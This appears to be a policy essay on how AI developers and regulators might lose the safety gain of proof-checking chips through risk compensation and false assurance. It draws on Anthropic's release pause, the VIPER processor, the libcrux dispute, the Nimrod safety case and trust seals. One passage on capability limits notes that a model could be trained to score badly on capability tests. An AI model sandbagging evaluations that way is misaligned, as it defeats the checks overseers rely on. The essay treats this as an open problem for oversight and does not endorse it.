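Anthropic provides the clearest case of a company withholding models because a particular safeguard was too weak. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until it could improve the classifiers that screen for misuse. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the classifiers still fell short of what Anthropic thinks stronger models need. The company had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

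In a separate decision, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and other safety work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers are the opposite of crowding out, at least for now.

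Classifiers had helped Anthropic release Opus 4 in 2025, and the same family of safeguards was now holding up its newer models. The policy could therefore allow a release or delay it, but it depended on Anthropic being able to find out that its classifiers were inadequate. Testers can attack a classifier thousands of times and count how often they get through, but a proof checker that reports only a pass gives no comparable warning about a bad world model. Even a company that would delay a release to improve its classifiers might therefore see no reason to wait for a better proof.

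Anthropic may also have had commercial motives for the pause. Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and critics were accusing it of pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors, so holding back may have helped its reputation as well as safety. This does not make the pause insincere, but a company might be less willing to pause again if investors took the delay as a sign of trouble.

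Amodei would like the law to take a similar approach. He suggested two ways to slow AI development: limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, or blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. CyberScoop reports that he is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making AI safer. That incentive is the second option's main advantage over limiting computing power. Its weakness is that it also rewards companies for persuading a regulator that their safeguards are good enough.

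He also proposed making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A compulsory wait gives people time to find faults in a safeguard before the developer relies on it. There was no such lag with Opus 4, which arrived together with its protections. Two weeks is not long for finding rare faults, though.

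### The missing comparison

All these decisions lack a record of what the company would have done without the safeguard. Suppose that every million users of an unprotected model cause 10 serious incidents a year. A company adds a safeguard that prevents 80 per cent of incidents, then releases the model to 3 million people, who cause 6 incidents a year. The same release could mean very different things:

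| Users the model would have had without the safeguard | Incidents without the safeguard | Incidents with it | Effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | Six more incidents a year |
| 1 million | 10 | 6 | Half of the expected gain is lost |
| 3 million | 30 | 6 | No offset |

If OpenAI would have followed its framework strictly, nobody outside the company would have used Astra without sufficient safeguards, so the safeguards made possible whatever harm and good the release has done. If competition would have pushed OpenAI to release Astra anyway, the safeguards prevented harm without increasing exposure to the model. Without Astra, some of its users might also have turned to another company's model with weaker protections. Outsiders cannot tell which of these possibilities is closest to the truth.

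The pauses are also hard to attribute to weak safeguards, because a company might have postponed a launch anyway if the model was not ready or the computers were busy. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and two companies are a small sample. Their decisions show that developers treat safeguards as a reason to deploy and weak safeguards as a reason to wait, but regulators can't use them to estimate how much riskier behavior would offset the safety benefit of proof-checking chips.

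### What companies would have to disclose

A company could help outsiders test whether safeguards lead it to take more risks by recording its plans before it knows whether a safeguard works. It would record which model it intends to release, when, to how many people and with what abilities, and what it would do if the safeguard failed or was late. It would also need to include models it decided not to release. Outsiders could then compare the plans with what happened. The comparison would be especially informative if a safeguard was delayed by an unexpected technical problem unrelated to the model's danger.

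They would also need figures for actual use, including internal use and the number of copies running at each level of capability. The company would have to run the same attacks against its old and new safeguards, because otherwise a higher score might only reflect an easier test. For proof-checking hardware, it would also have to publish the specification and world model behind each proof, and any changes it made to them after a failed proof attempt.

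Self-reporting would let companies present themselves favorably. A company could exaggerate what it had planned to release without the safeguard, to make the safeguard seem to have prevented more harm. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes Amodei's admission that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

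Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to verify whether the companies keep their safety commitments. The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic. Embedded evaluators could compare a company's stated release plan with its internal launch schedules and orders for computing power, which would be hard to falsify consistently.

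Existing disclosure rules are a possible starting point. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But describing a company's safety procedures does not show what it would have released without them.

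METR wants investigators of AI accidents to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To detect risk compensation, investigators would also have to ask whether the developer had approved the activity because it trusted those safeguards. Emails and approval forms written before the accident would be better evidence of that than later recollections.

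## Checking whether "proven safe" claims more than the proof

A seller who advertises "water that is mathematically proven safe" may have only a proof that one version of a program keeps chlorine below a limit, given certain sensors. A regulator can check for this gap by writing out what the claim literally means and looking for a proof of exactly that. Two groups of researchers did this for a British computer chip in the late 1980s, and their findings still apply to claims about AI.

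### The VIPER microprocessor

A research station of the British Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a 32-bit microprocessor, for aircraft, nuclear power stations and other systems in which a fault could kill people. Its designers kept it simple and intended from the start to have it proved correct. By 1988 promoters were claiming that VIPER was the first processor on sale with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

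The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and registers. The major-state level splits an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The block level divides the processor into large parts, and the gate level is the detailed circuit. To prove that the circuit does what the top level requires, someone has to connect the two without a gap. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review for NASA, went through the connections one at a time:

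| Connection | What people did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state level | Avra Cohn of Cambridge University completed a machine-checked proof of more than a million steps | Nobody connected the major-state level to anything below it |
| Top level to block level | Cohn worked out what the block design does for each instruction | Nobody proved that these results match the top level |
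| Block level to gate level | The designers compared the two in simulations with more than 6,000 input patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns covered every case, and the simulations tested the arithmetic unit only in slices |

The top level also did not cover resetting the processor or stopping it when the memory fails to respond, although the second was one of VIPER's safety features. It did not define signed numbers either, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program added two of them correctly.

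One of the designers had earlier proved the first connection by hand. Cohn then found an error in the major-state description that invalidated the designer's proof. In that description, the processor checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. The manufactured chips did not have this fault, but manufacturers were already building them when Cohn's group began work and seem to have used different design documents. A proof about one set of documents gives little assurance about a chip built from another.

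Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They had an interest in the comparison because Hunt had designed a rival verified processor, which they repeatedly present as a better example. But Cohn had reached a similar conclusion about a project she had worked on. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote the foreword to the NASA review. He conceded that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device, but he was confident that the design was correct, based on testing, simulation and informal argument. He also reported that a newer tool had since confirmed most of the low-level design of a later version.

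Nobody showed that VIPER was dangerous, and its designers specified it more thoroughly than they could have with ordinary engineering practice. But the word "proof" was a problem because a buyer could reasonably have taken it to mean that design faults were impossible, when engineers had only looked hard for them and found none.

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn argues that anyone who calls a system "verified" should also state which level of the design the proof reached, which behaviour it left out and what it assumed about normal operation. A formal theorem includes those assumptions, but an advertisement can easily omit them. She guesses that a proof about an abstract design contributes only a little to the reliability of a real system, which also depends on its operators and mechanical parts, so the word "verified" must never give "a false sense of security".

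Charter Technologies, a company that had sold development tools for VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented the proof. Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so no judge decided how much a seller must have proved before advertising a proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the case in his history *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

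### Verified cryptography in 2026

A similar argument began in February 2026 over libcrux, an encryption library from the company Cryspen. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) contrasted bugs in the library with Cryspen's description of it as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance".

By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had described 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in verified distributed systems, where most bugs were in the ordinary code around the proved part. The other four vulnerabilities were in the specifications and proofs, including a false proof about converting data into bytes and a wrong specification of multiplication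 that undermined other proofs built on it.

A week after the first disclosure, Cryspen's co-founder had replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He explained that some of libcrux was still unverified, that the code repository recorded which parts had proofs, and that the library was an early release. He supported formal verification with figures from HACL\*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. It contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years the team twice found mistakes in its specifications, and users more often found bugs in the unverified part. Reviewers of such a library can concentrate on a little over 1 per cent of the code, which is a large practical benefit.

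Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bug. A program can work properly even if its specification is wrong, so a faulty specification is not always a bug in the code. But the proof then doesn't show that the program does what its users need, so they lose the assurance they were promised.

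In April the critics turned to the tool that translates Cryspen's code into a form its prover can handle. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts 16 vulnerabilities across six of the company's projects. All these counts come from one side of a bitter dispute. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and rejected working fixes. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient. He later conceded to a reporter that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to the flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

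Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon's verified cryptographic code may be the most useful part of his work for a regulator. He found the same types of failure in both projects, but the developers differed greatly in how clearly they explained what their proofs covered and how consistently they reran them. Some mistakes at the boundary of what a proof covers are probably unavoidable, but developers can still describe that boundary accurately.

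### The Nimrod safety case

People can draw false assurance from a safety document that contains no formal proof. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a *safety case*, which British regulations had required for military aircraft since 2002. A safety case is a document that identifies the hazards that could cause an accident and explains how people will control them.

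*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in its executive summary (reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

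Two other organisations could have caught this. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and later classed the fatal hazard as "tolerable". Everyone involved tended to assume the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. His conclusion is strong evidence of false assurance but not of risk compensation, because he did not find that the RAF flew the Nimrod more dangerously after receiving the safety case. The harm came from a lost chance to find the fault. A proof-checking mandate could cause similar harm without any developer becoming more reckless, if people stopped looking for hazards because a proof had been approved.

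Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised a wider culture of "paper safety" in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, and auditors checked that the correct procedure had been followed without asking whether the argument was any good. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew it had a safety case. A judge investigating a British rail disaster had heard similar complaints several years earlier.

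Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would start by asking what could go wrong instead of trying to show that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted operators and maintainers to play a major role in writing them. An AI developer could follow this advice by publishing each proof with a short list of the hazards it does not address.

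### Why weak certificates attract the wrong applicants

BAE Systems had to produce a safety case. Voluntary certification has a further problem, since the people most eager for a certificate may be the least deserving.

In the 2000s, a website could pay an organisation such as TRUSTe for a seal to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without seals among about half a million of the most popular sites. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

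| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4 per cent |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5 per cent |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0 per cent |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5 per cent |

TRUSTe's sites still did worse when Edelman allowed for popularity, and when he compared only sites with web forms or downloads. BBBOnLine, which examined its applicants more thoroughly, appears to have done better, but three bad sites are too few to establish this, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was in the opposite direction.

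A certificate is evidence that its holder is trustworthy only if trustworthy applicants get it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 1 in 590 trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 1 in 264 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

For example, suppose a certificate for water-treatment software costs £50,000 and almost any program can pass. A seller with ten years of good results does not apply, because its customers already trust it and the certificate would add only £20,000 in sales. A seller with a history of concealed failures does apply, because looking respectable would gain it £200,000. Economists call this *adverse selection*. The second seller would not apply if the test were strict enough that it had to spend £500,000 on repairs to pass.

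TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, because the sites it certified paid its fees. It reportedly withdrew only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require any change. Its first members were well-known companies, which gave the seal a good reputation that less reputable sites could later use. In January 1998, none of its 28 members was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006, 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members were, although he had to judge earlier members by their later behaviour.

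TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, answering that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Neither fact shows that certified sites were better than the rest. A stronger defence was that TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy and did not forbid everything SiteAdvisor counted as bad behaviour, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Edelman accepts that the two standards differ, but argues that users treated the seal as a general sign of good business practice. These users were reading a narrow certificate as a broad one, as a buyer might have done with VIPER.

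A mandate would remove some of this adverse selection, because both safe and unsafe developers would need a proof. The problem could return if the law let developers choose among several approved specifications or certifiers, since the most lenient would attract developers who expected to fail the others. Developers might also buy voluntary certificates to suggest that they go beyond the legal minimum.

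### Safety-washing and honest mistakes

In about 2022, writers on AI began to use the word *safety-washing*, modelled on "greenwashing", for presenting AI as safer than it is. A well-known example of greenwashing is a hotel that asks guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment when its main aim is to save on laundry. Similarly, an AI company might adopt whichever definition of safety is easiest to satisfy, or publicise a safety team that has no power to stop a release.

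Accusations of safety-washing in AI are harder to settle than accusations about pollution. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers disagree about what makes an AI system safe, so a critic may accuse a company of safety-washing just because the critic favors a different approach.

In a 2024 study called *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tried to test one version of the problem. They used general tests to give each of dozens of AI models a single capability score, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many of the benchmarks followed it closely, so a company could report a higher "safety" score when it had only made a more capable model. The models in the study are now old, but anyone can apply the method to newer ones. When a benchmark closely follows capability, a company cannot credit a higher score to its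 safety work, though the benchmark may still be useful because more capable models may be safer in some respects.

A proof is less open to this confusion because it establishes a specific property. But a developer could still choose properties that are easy to prove and let the public assume they are the important ones.

Many people overstate what was proven without intent to deceive. An engineer's careful paragraph may lose its qualifications when a marketing department cuts it to a sentence, and a minister may then remember only one word. Bhargavan wrote that he had learned to resist oversimplifying to reach a wider audience, and Cryspen began revising its documentation the week he replied to his critics.

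An investigator can often separate deception from misunderstanding by finding out what people knew when they made a claim and how they responded to correction. BAE Systems, for example, knew how many hazards it had left open. A company that keeps using a misleading phrase after outsiders have explained the problem can no longer call it a misunderstanding. Penalties may deter concealment like BAE's, but they will not help a plant manager who sincerely believes that "verified" means "safe" and needs plainer wording.

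Whether the seller meant to deceive matters when deciding whom to punish, but less when predicting accidents. A manager who dismisses the night engineer because of a misleading certificate creates the same danger either way.

### What outsiders can inspect

Formal claims have an advantage over most other safety claims because outsiders can examine exactly what they mean. Outsiders can look up the definitions in a formal specification and find a missing case, which they can't do when a company says that it "takes safety seriously" or that its model is "well aligned". VIPER's designers put the design in the public domain and wrote its most abstract descriptions in a language suited to proof, so Cohn could say precisely what was missing. Cryspen publishes its code and proofs, so Kobeissi could find the wrong constant in a specification. In both cases, the embarrassment came partly from openness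 that few AI companies match.

Cohn also described how researchers could make outside checking easier by agreeing on a standard format for proofs. Outsiders at another site could then check a developer's proof with a different program, so they would have to trust their own software but not the developer's.

The advantage disappears if the developer keeps the important parts secret. VIPER's gate-level designs were proprietary, and its designers never published their simulation analyses. AI developers would have commercial reasons to withhold a specification or world model, and sometimes security reasons, since a list of what a safeguard ignores could help an attacker. A regulator could let vetted inspectors see this material in private, but the public would then have to rely on the inspectors.

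Somebody competent also has to read what is available. QinetiQ could have read the Nimrod reports but did not. Even a diligent reader can miss a mistake. Cohn's first formal description of VIPER's block level had two lines swapped, but its results looked plausible, and she noticed the error only by chance. Inspection is most likely to work when the specification is short, when people who know the physical system take part, and when at least one of them is paid to find faults.

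### Questions to put to a claim

A regulator, journalist or customer can test a claim of proof with five questions. The table answers them for VIPER and gives the kind of answer that the seller of the chlorine program should be able to supply:

| Question | VIPER | The chlorine program |
|---|---|---|
| What was proved? | That two abstract descriptions of the processor agree | That the water leaving the plant never contains more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre |
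| About which version? | Models with only an informal connection to the chips | The exact program now running, identified by a digital fingerprint |
| Under which assumptions? | Among others, that nobody resets the processor and the memory always responds | Sensor errors of at most 0.1 milligrams per litre, and water flow within a stated range |
| Checked by whom? | A theorem prover for one connection, with a later outside review | The chip for the proof, and named engineers who do not work for the seller for the specification and world model |
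| Valid until when? | Until the design changed, as it did for a later version | Until someone changes the program, sensors or treatment process, and for a year at most |

The seller's first answer should state a measurable property in a complete sentence. "Safe", "secure" and "aligned" are not enough, because a proof needs a definition of each. If the seller names a standard, the next step is to find out what it requires, as TRUSTe's users would have needed to do.

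People often forget to ask which version of a program the proof covers. Bhargavan points out that verified code may lose its guarantee when someone modifies it, so Cryspen reruns its proofs before accepting changes. An AI developer that updates a product every week should be able to show that the proof covers this week's program. A chip that checks the proof against the program would confirm this automatically, but only for software that the chip runs.

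Assumptions deserve the most time because, as the earlier calculations showed, they can matter far more than the proved figure. It also helps to ask what the developer would expect to see if an assumption were false, and whether anyone is watching for it. The answer to "Checked by whom?" must also include who judged whether the specification describes the harm that worries the public, and who paid them.

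The last question applies even if the program never changes. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old aircraft often described the aircraft as originally designed, ignoring decades of wear. A chlorine sensor also drifts with age, and the proof will remain valid even after its assumption about the sensor has become false. Instead of "mathematically proven safe", a fair advertisement might read: "This version keeps chlorine within the legal limit while the sensors are accurate to 0.1 milligrams per litre. Independent engineers last checked them in March."

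## Designing and monitoring a mandate so that its safety gain is not lost

Fair advertising can keep a plant manager from overestimating what a proof guarantees, but it does not restrain a developer who fully understands the proof and expands the system's use because of it. A regulator therefore also needs to limit how far developers may expand the use of a certified system and measure whether total harm is falling. These limits and measurements have drawbacks, and some of them weaken the incentive to build the hardware at all.

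### Limits on capability and scale

A fixed limit on training computation or running copies is the surest way to keep developers from offsetting the safety gain, because a developer at the limit cannot expand however safe it feels. The main argument against such limits is that they go out of date. A rule may fail to count further training and copying from larger models, and Ansari notes that a developer can also enlarge a model after its initial training or let it compute for longer when it answers. The regulator could lower the limit, but a low limit would also restrict universities and businesses with harmless projects.

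A limit on capability would address the public's worries more directly than a limit on computation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could test a model regularly during training and stop training once it scored above a set level. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and they describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem. Until someone solves it, a limit on computation that the regulator reviews every year is cruder but harder to cheat.

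A regulator could apply Trammell's preference for protecting modest systems by first approving specifications for narrow uses such as water treatment, and by keeping the most capable general systems under a fixed limit even if they come with a proof.

### Licences that expire and grow in stages

If a chip's permission to run expires, a regulator can correct a mistake without tracking down every chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, describes chips that need an active licence, which runs out after a set time or amount of computation. In one design that Ansari cites, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Expiry also forces owners to install security updates and requires someone to check again that the proof's assumptions are still true.

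People come to depend on whatever the licence permits. If a town relies on AI dosing, a regulator will hesitate to let the licence lapse and may renew it automatically. The licence should therefore require a tested fallback, such as engineers who can take over the pumps at a day's notice. Foreign buyers also worry about who controls the licence, and Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one government disable their computers. CNAS suggests that issuing a licence could require the agreement of several parties, including governments and companies, although this would make it harder to act quickly.

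Regulators can also expand licences in stages. The water company's program might start at 20 plants, then move to 100 and later 500, with a review before each increase. An early failure then does less damage, and people have time to notice changes in behaviour. But a small stage provides little evidence about rare accidents. If 20 plants run for a year without an accident, the upper limit on the true risk, at 95 per cent confidence, is still 14 per cent per plant per year. If 500 plants do so, the limit at the same confidence level is 0.6 per cent. A regulator should not treat an accident-free first stage as evidence that the program is safe enough for a whole country.

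### Why tamper-evident may be a better standard than tamper-proof

A mandate also has to say how well the chip must resist attack. A tamper-proof chip would withstand any attempt to alter it. A tamper-evident chip only has to show afterwards that someone tried. Ansari argues for the tamper-evident standard, by analogy with nuclear inspections, and considers three kinds of attacker:

- Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which current methods can largely deal with.
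- Well-funded criminals may measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage to extract secrets or corrupt the licence check.
- States with specialised laboratories can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive.

The chip only has to make cheating cost more than compliance to deter companies and criminals, but against states it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find. CNAS likewise considers enclosures useful even if they are not completely tamper-proof.

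A tamper-evident standard may also reduce false assurance. A ministry that had bought "tamper-proof" chips might dismiss its inspectors, whereas tamper-evident chips plainly need inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof chip as effectively a tamper-evident one with built-in enforcement, and estimates that it would take one to five years to develop.

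Evidence of tampering is not always enough, because inspectors find it only afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends tamper-evident enclosures where inspectors can reach the chips and stopping misuse is not urgent. Those enclosures may be enough to protect a count of training operations, but chips that hold a dangerous model's weights need an enclosure that wipes its keys when someone breaks in, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Seals can also fail, and attackers can apparently defeat some of those used in the Cold War.

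Inspections also have to be unpredictable. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment first. Inspectors should take some chips apart as well, to look for backdoors added at the factory, which Ansari regards as a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. A random sample of 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip if 1 in 100 has been altered, but only a 3 per cent chance if 1 in 10,000 has.

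### Guarding against premature confidence

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, warned against premature confidence in chip mechanisms in a 2024 post, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, illustrates the same concern with a hypothetical official responsible for handling an extinction-level threat, who treats secure areas on chips as a cure for every problem of trust. CNAS supports chip mechanisms but warns that governments that rush them without enough research and testing may have to choose between security and usability.

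A regulator can counter this by publishing an estimate of the risk that remains. For the water company, the notice might say that the chance of a poisoning in a year is between 1 in 170 and 1 in 9,900, depending on how reliable the assumptions are, instead of repeating the proved figure of one in a million. Trammell recommends favouring safety measures whose benefits people underestimate. People are likely to overestimate the benefits of a measure with "proof" in its name, so it needs a prominent correction.

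Published estimates depend heavily on judgement, and a developer may treat the low end of the range as permission to expand. The regulator could publish the range and the main assumptions behind it, but give only vetted inspectors the details that might help an attacker.

Independent attempts to break the system provide evidence for these estimates. CNAS wants the American cybersecurity agency to explore paying outsiders who find flaws in AI chips. A mandate could offer one prize for getting the chip to accept an invalid proof and another for finding a way to cause harm while every proof remains valid. The second prize should be larger. Someone could win it by showing how the chlorine program could make people ill while keeping chlorine below 4 milligrams per litre.

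The regulator needs a plan for when an attack succeeds, since one flaw could affect every chip. It could keep the flaw secret for a short, fixed period while owners repair it or switch to their fallback. An unsuccessful attack can create false assurance, so the published result should include how long the attackers worked and what access they had.

### Liability and the other safeguards

If developers remained liable after certification, they would have a reason to keep looking for mistakes in their world models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the general point that legal responsibility creates economic incentives that technical safeguards do not.

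A developer who remains liable after doing everything the law asks may face ruin, and may respond by hiding problems or staying out of useful markets. Liability also deters little when the possible damage far exceeds what the company is worth. A reasonable compromise is to let a court consider the proof as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, and to require insurance for the largest systems. An insurer would then have its own reason to question the world model, provided the state does not promise to cover the loss.

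A further rule would keep other safeguards in force. Petrie and colleagues list inspections, whistleblower rewards, intelligence work, satellite and other technical surveillance, and the tracking of money. They point out that governments could introduce many of these sooner than the chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblower programmes can help with every part of checking an agreement, while verification by the chips still faces unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, asks whether controls built into chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions at all.

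The regulator could require anyone who wants to drop a safeguard to show that it is no longer needed. Keeping every safeguard forever would be wasteful, since an obsolete test may take up staff who could do something more useful. For example, a water company that wanted to stop daily sampling would first stop it at a few plants. Inspectors would continue to take samples there, but would tell the operators the results only if they found danger. If the samples caught problems that the chip missed, the company would have to keep daily sampling.

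### What the restrictions cost

Delaying a useful technology does harm. Suppose AI dosing prevents ten cases of illness a year at each plant. Holding the program at 500 plants instead of 900 then means 4,000 more cases a year, which the regulator has to weigh against the accidents prevented by the delay. O'Gara and colleagues list cost, effects on operations and lead time among the questions still to be studied for chip mechanisms, so nobody can yet reliably estimate the total burden of a mandate.

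Strict rules also remove much of the reason to want the chips. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from an American think tank, also presents wider deployment as a benefit of the hardware. CNAS proposes a similar bargain for exports to certain countries, in which officials would normally approve chips with secure location checks and refuse chips without them. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* reports that hardware security projects already struggle to attract adopters and money.

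A legal duty reduces this problem at home, since companies must comply whether or not they gain by it. It does not help with foreign buyers, or during the years before the hardware exists. The regulator could offer rewards that do not increase exposure, such as research grants, government purchases and lower fees. IFP estimates that a three-year public programme costing about $30 million could take the technology far enough for industry to continue, which is a small expense compared with the risk of loosening limits in return for cooperation. Some extra freedom may still be necessary, but the regulator should grant it in stages and count the added exposure against the mandate's safety gain.

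### Measuring how developers respond

The regulator should measure total harm as well as harm per use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that a more reliable component doesn't guarantee a safer system; for example, more accurate image classification makes automated surveillance more effective. Environmental researchers face the same problem when efficiency encourages people to use more of something. Designers of self-driving electric cars aim to cut emissions per mile, but *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, cites an estimate that these cars may cause about 8 per cent more greenhouse gas emissions than ordinary electric ones once manufacturing, extra travel and new infrastructure are included.

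Measurement has to start before the mandate, and preferably before developers expect it, because they may change their plans in anticipation. Some of the data already exist. Ansari reports that cloud companies record chip-hours, the types of chip in use, network traffic and power consumption for billing and operations. Software can use such records to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

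| What to record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plans for releases, including cancelled ones | What developers would have done without the mandate | Companies may exaggerate their earlier plans |
| Chip-hours and running copies at each level of capability | Growth in exposure | Work may have moved to uncovered chips |
| Staff and money for testing, monitoring and inspections | Crowding out | A cheaper method can reduce spending without reducing safety |
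| Near misses per unit of use | Whether the safeguard works as well as expected | Better reporting can look like greater danger |
| Changes to other safety rules | Whether governments relaxed because of the chips | Rules also change for unrelated reasons |

Spending on other safeguards may be especially hard to trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that audits of how organisations manage AI safety are uncommon. Many developers would therefore have no baseline when the mandate starts. The paper also notes that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed a risk threshold or new regulations took effect. The regulator should keep dated copies of each framework to see what companies removed.

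The regulator needs a comparison group because AI use would probably grow even without the mandate. If use rises by 80 per cent on covered hardware and 50 per cent on similar uncovered hardware, the mandate may account for the difference. The comparison fails if developers move their riskiest work to uncovered hardware, which would make covered hardware look safer than it is. Some movement of this kind is likely, since Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The regulator should track each company's total use across both kinds of hardware.

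Companies that adopt the chips early may be unusually careful or unusually eager to expand, so comparing them with later adopters could mislead. Choosing at random which companies start first, much as the Munich trial assigned taxis with anti-lock brakes, would make the comparison fairer. Even then, a company that has to wait may speed up because its rival has started, and the difference between the two would understate the mandate's effect. Comparing separate industries or countries reduces that problem but makes the groups less alike.

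A regulator could get an early warning of risk compensation from a quick experiment on the managers who approve releases. One version of the question would describe a risky choice and ask how likely they are to go ahead. A second version would add that a new regulation has reduced the risk. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests AI models for risk compensation in a similar way. The managers' answers would be weak evidence, since people may say what sounds responsible, but a large difference between the versions would be a reason to watch those companies closely.

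Developers take time to adjust, so good results in the first year are only weak evidence that the safety gain will last. The regulator should commit in advance to publishing results for perhaps ten years, and monitor chip orders and applications to build data centres for early signs of growth.

### Why rare catastrophes require other evidence

Counting disasters reveals little about a safeguard when they are rare. If it cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the chance of 20 years without one rises only from 82 to 90 per cent. The regulator therefore has to estimate the risk from its parts:

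Expected disasters = units of use × near misses per unit × share of near misses that become disasters

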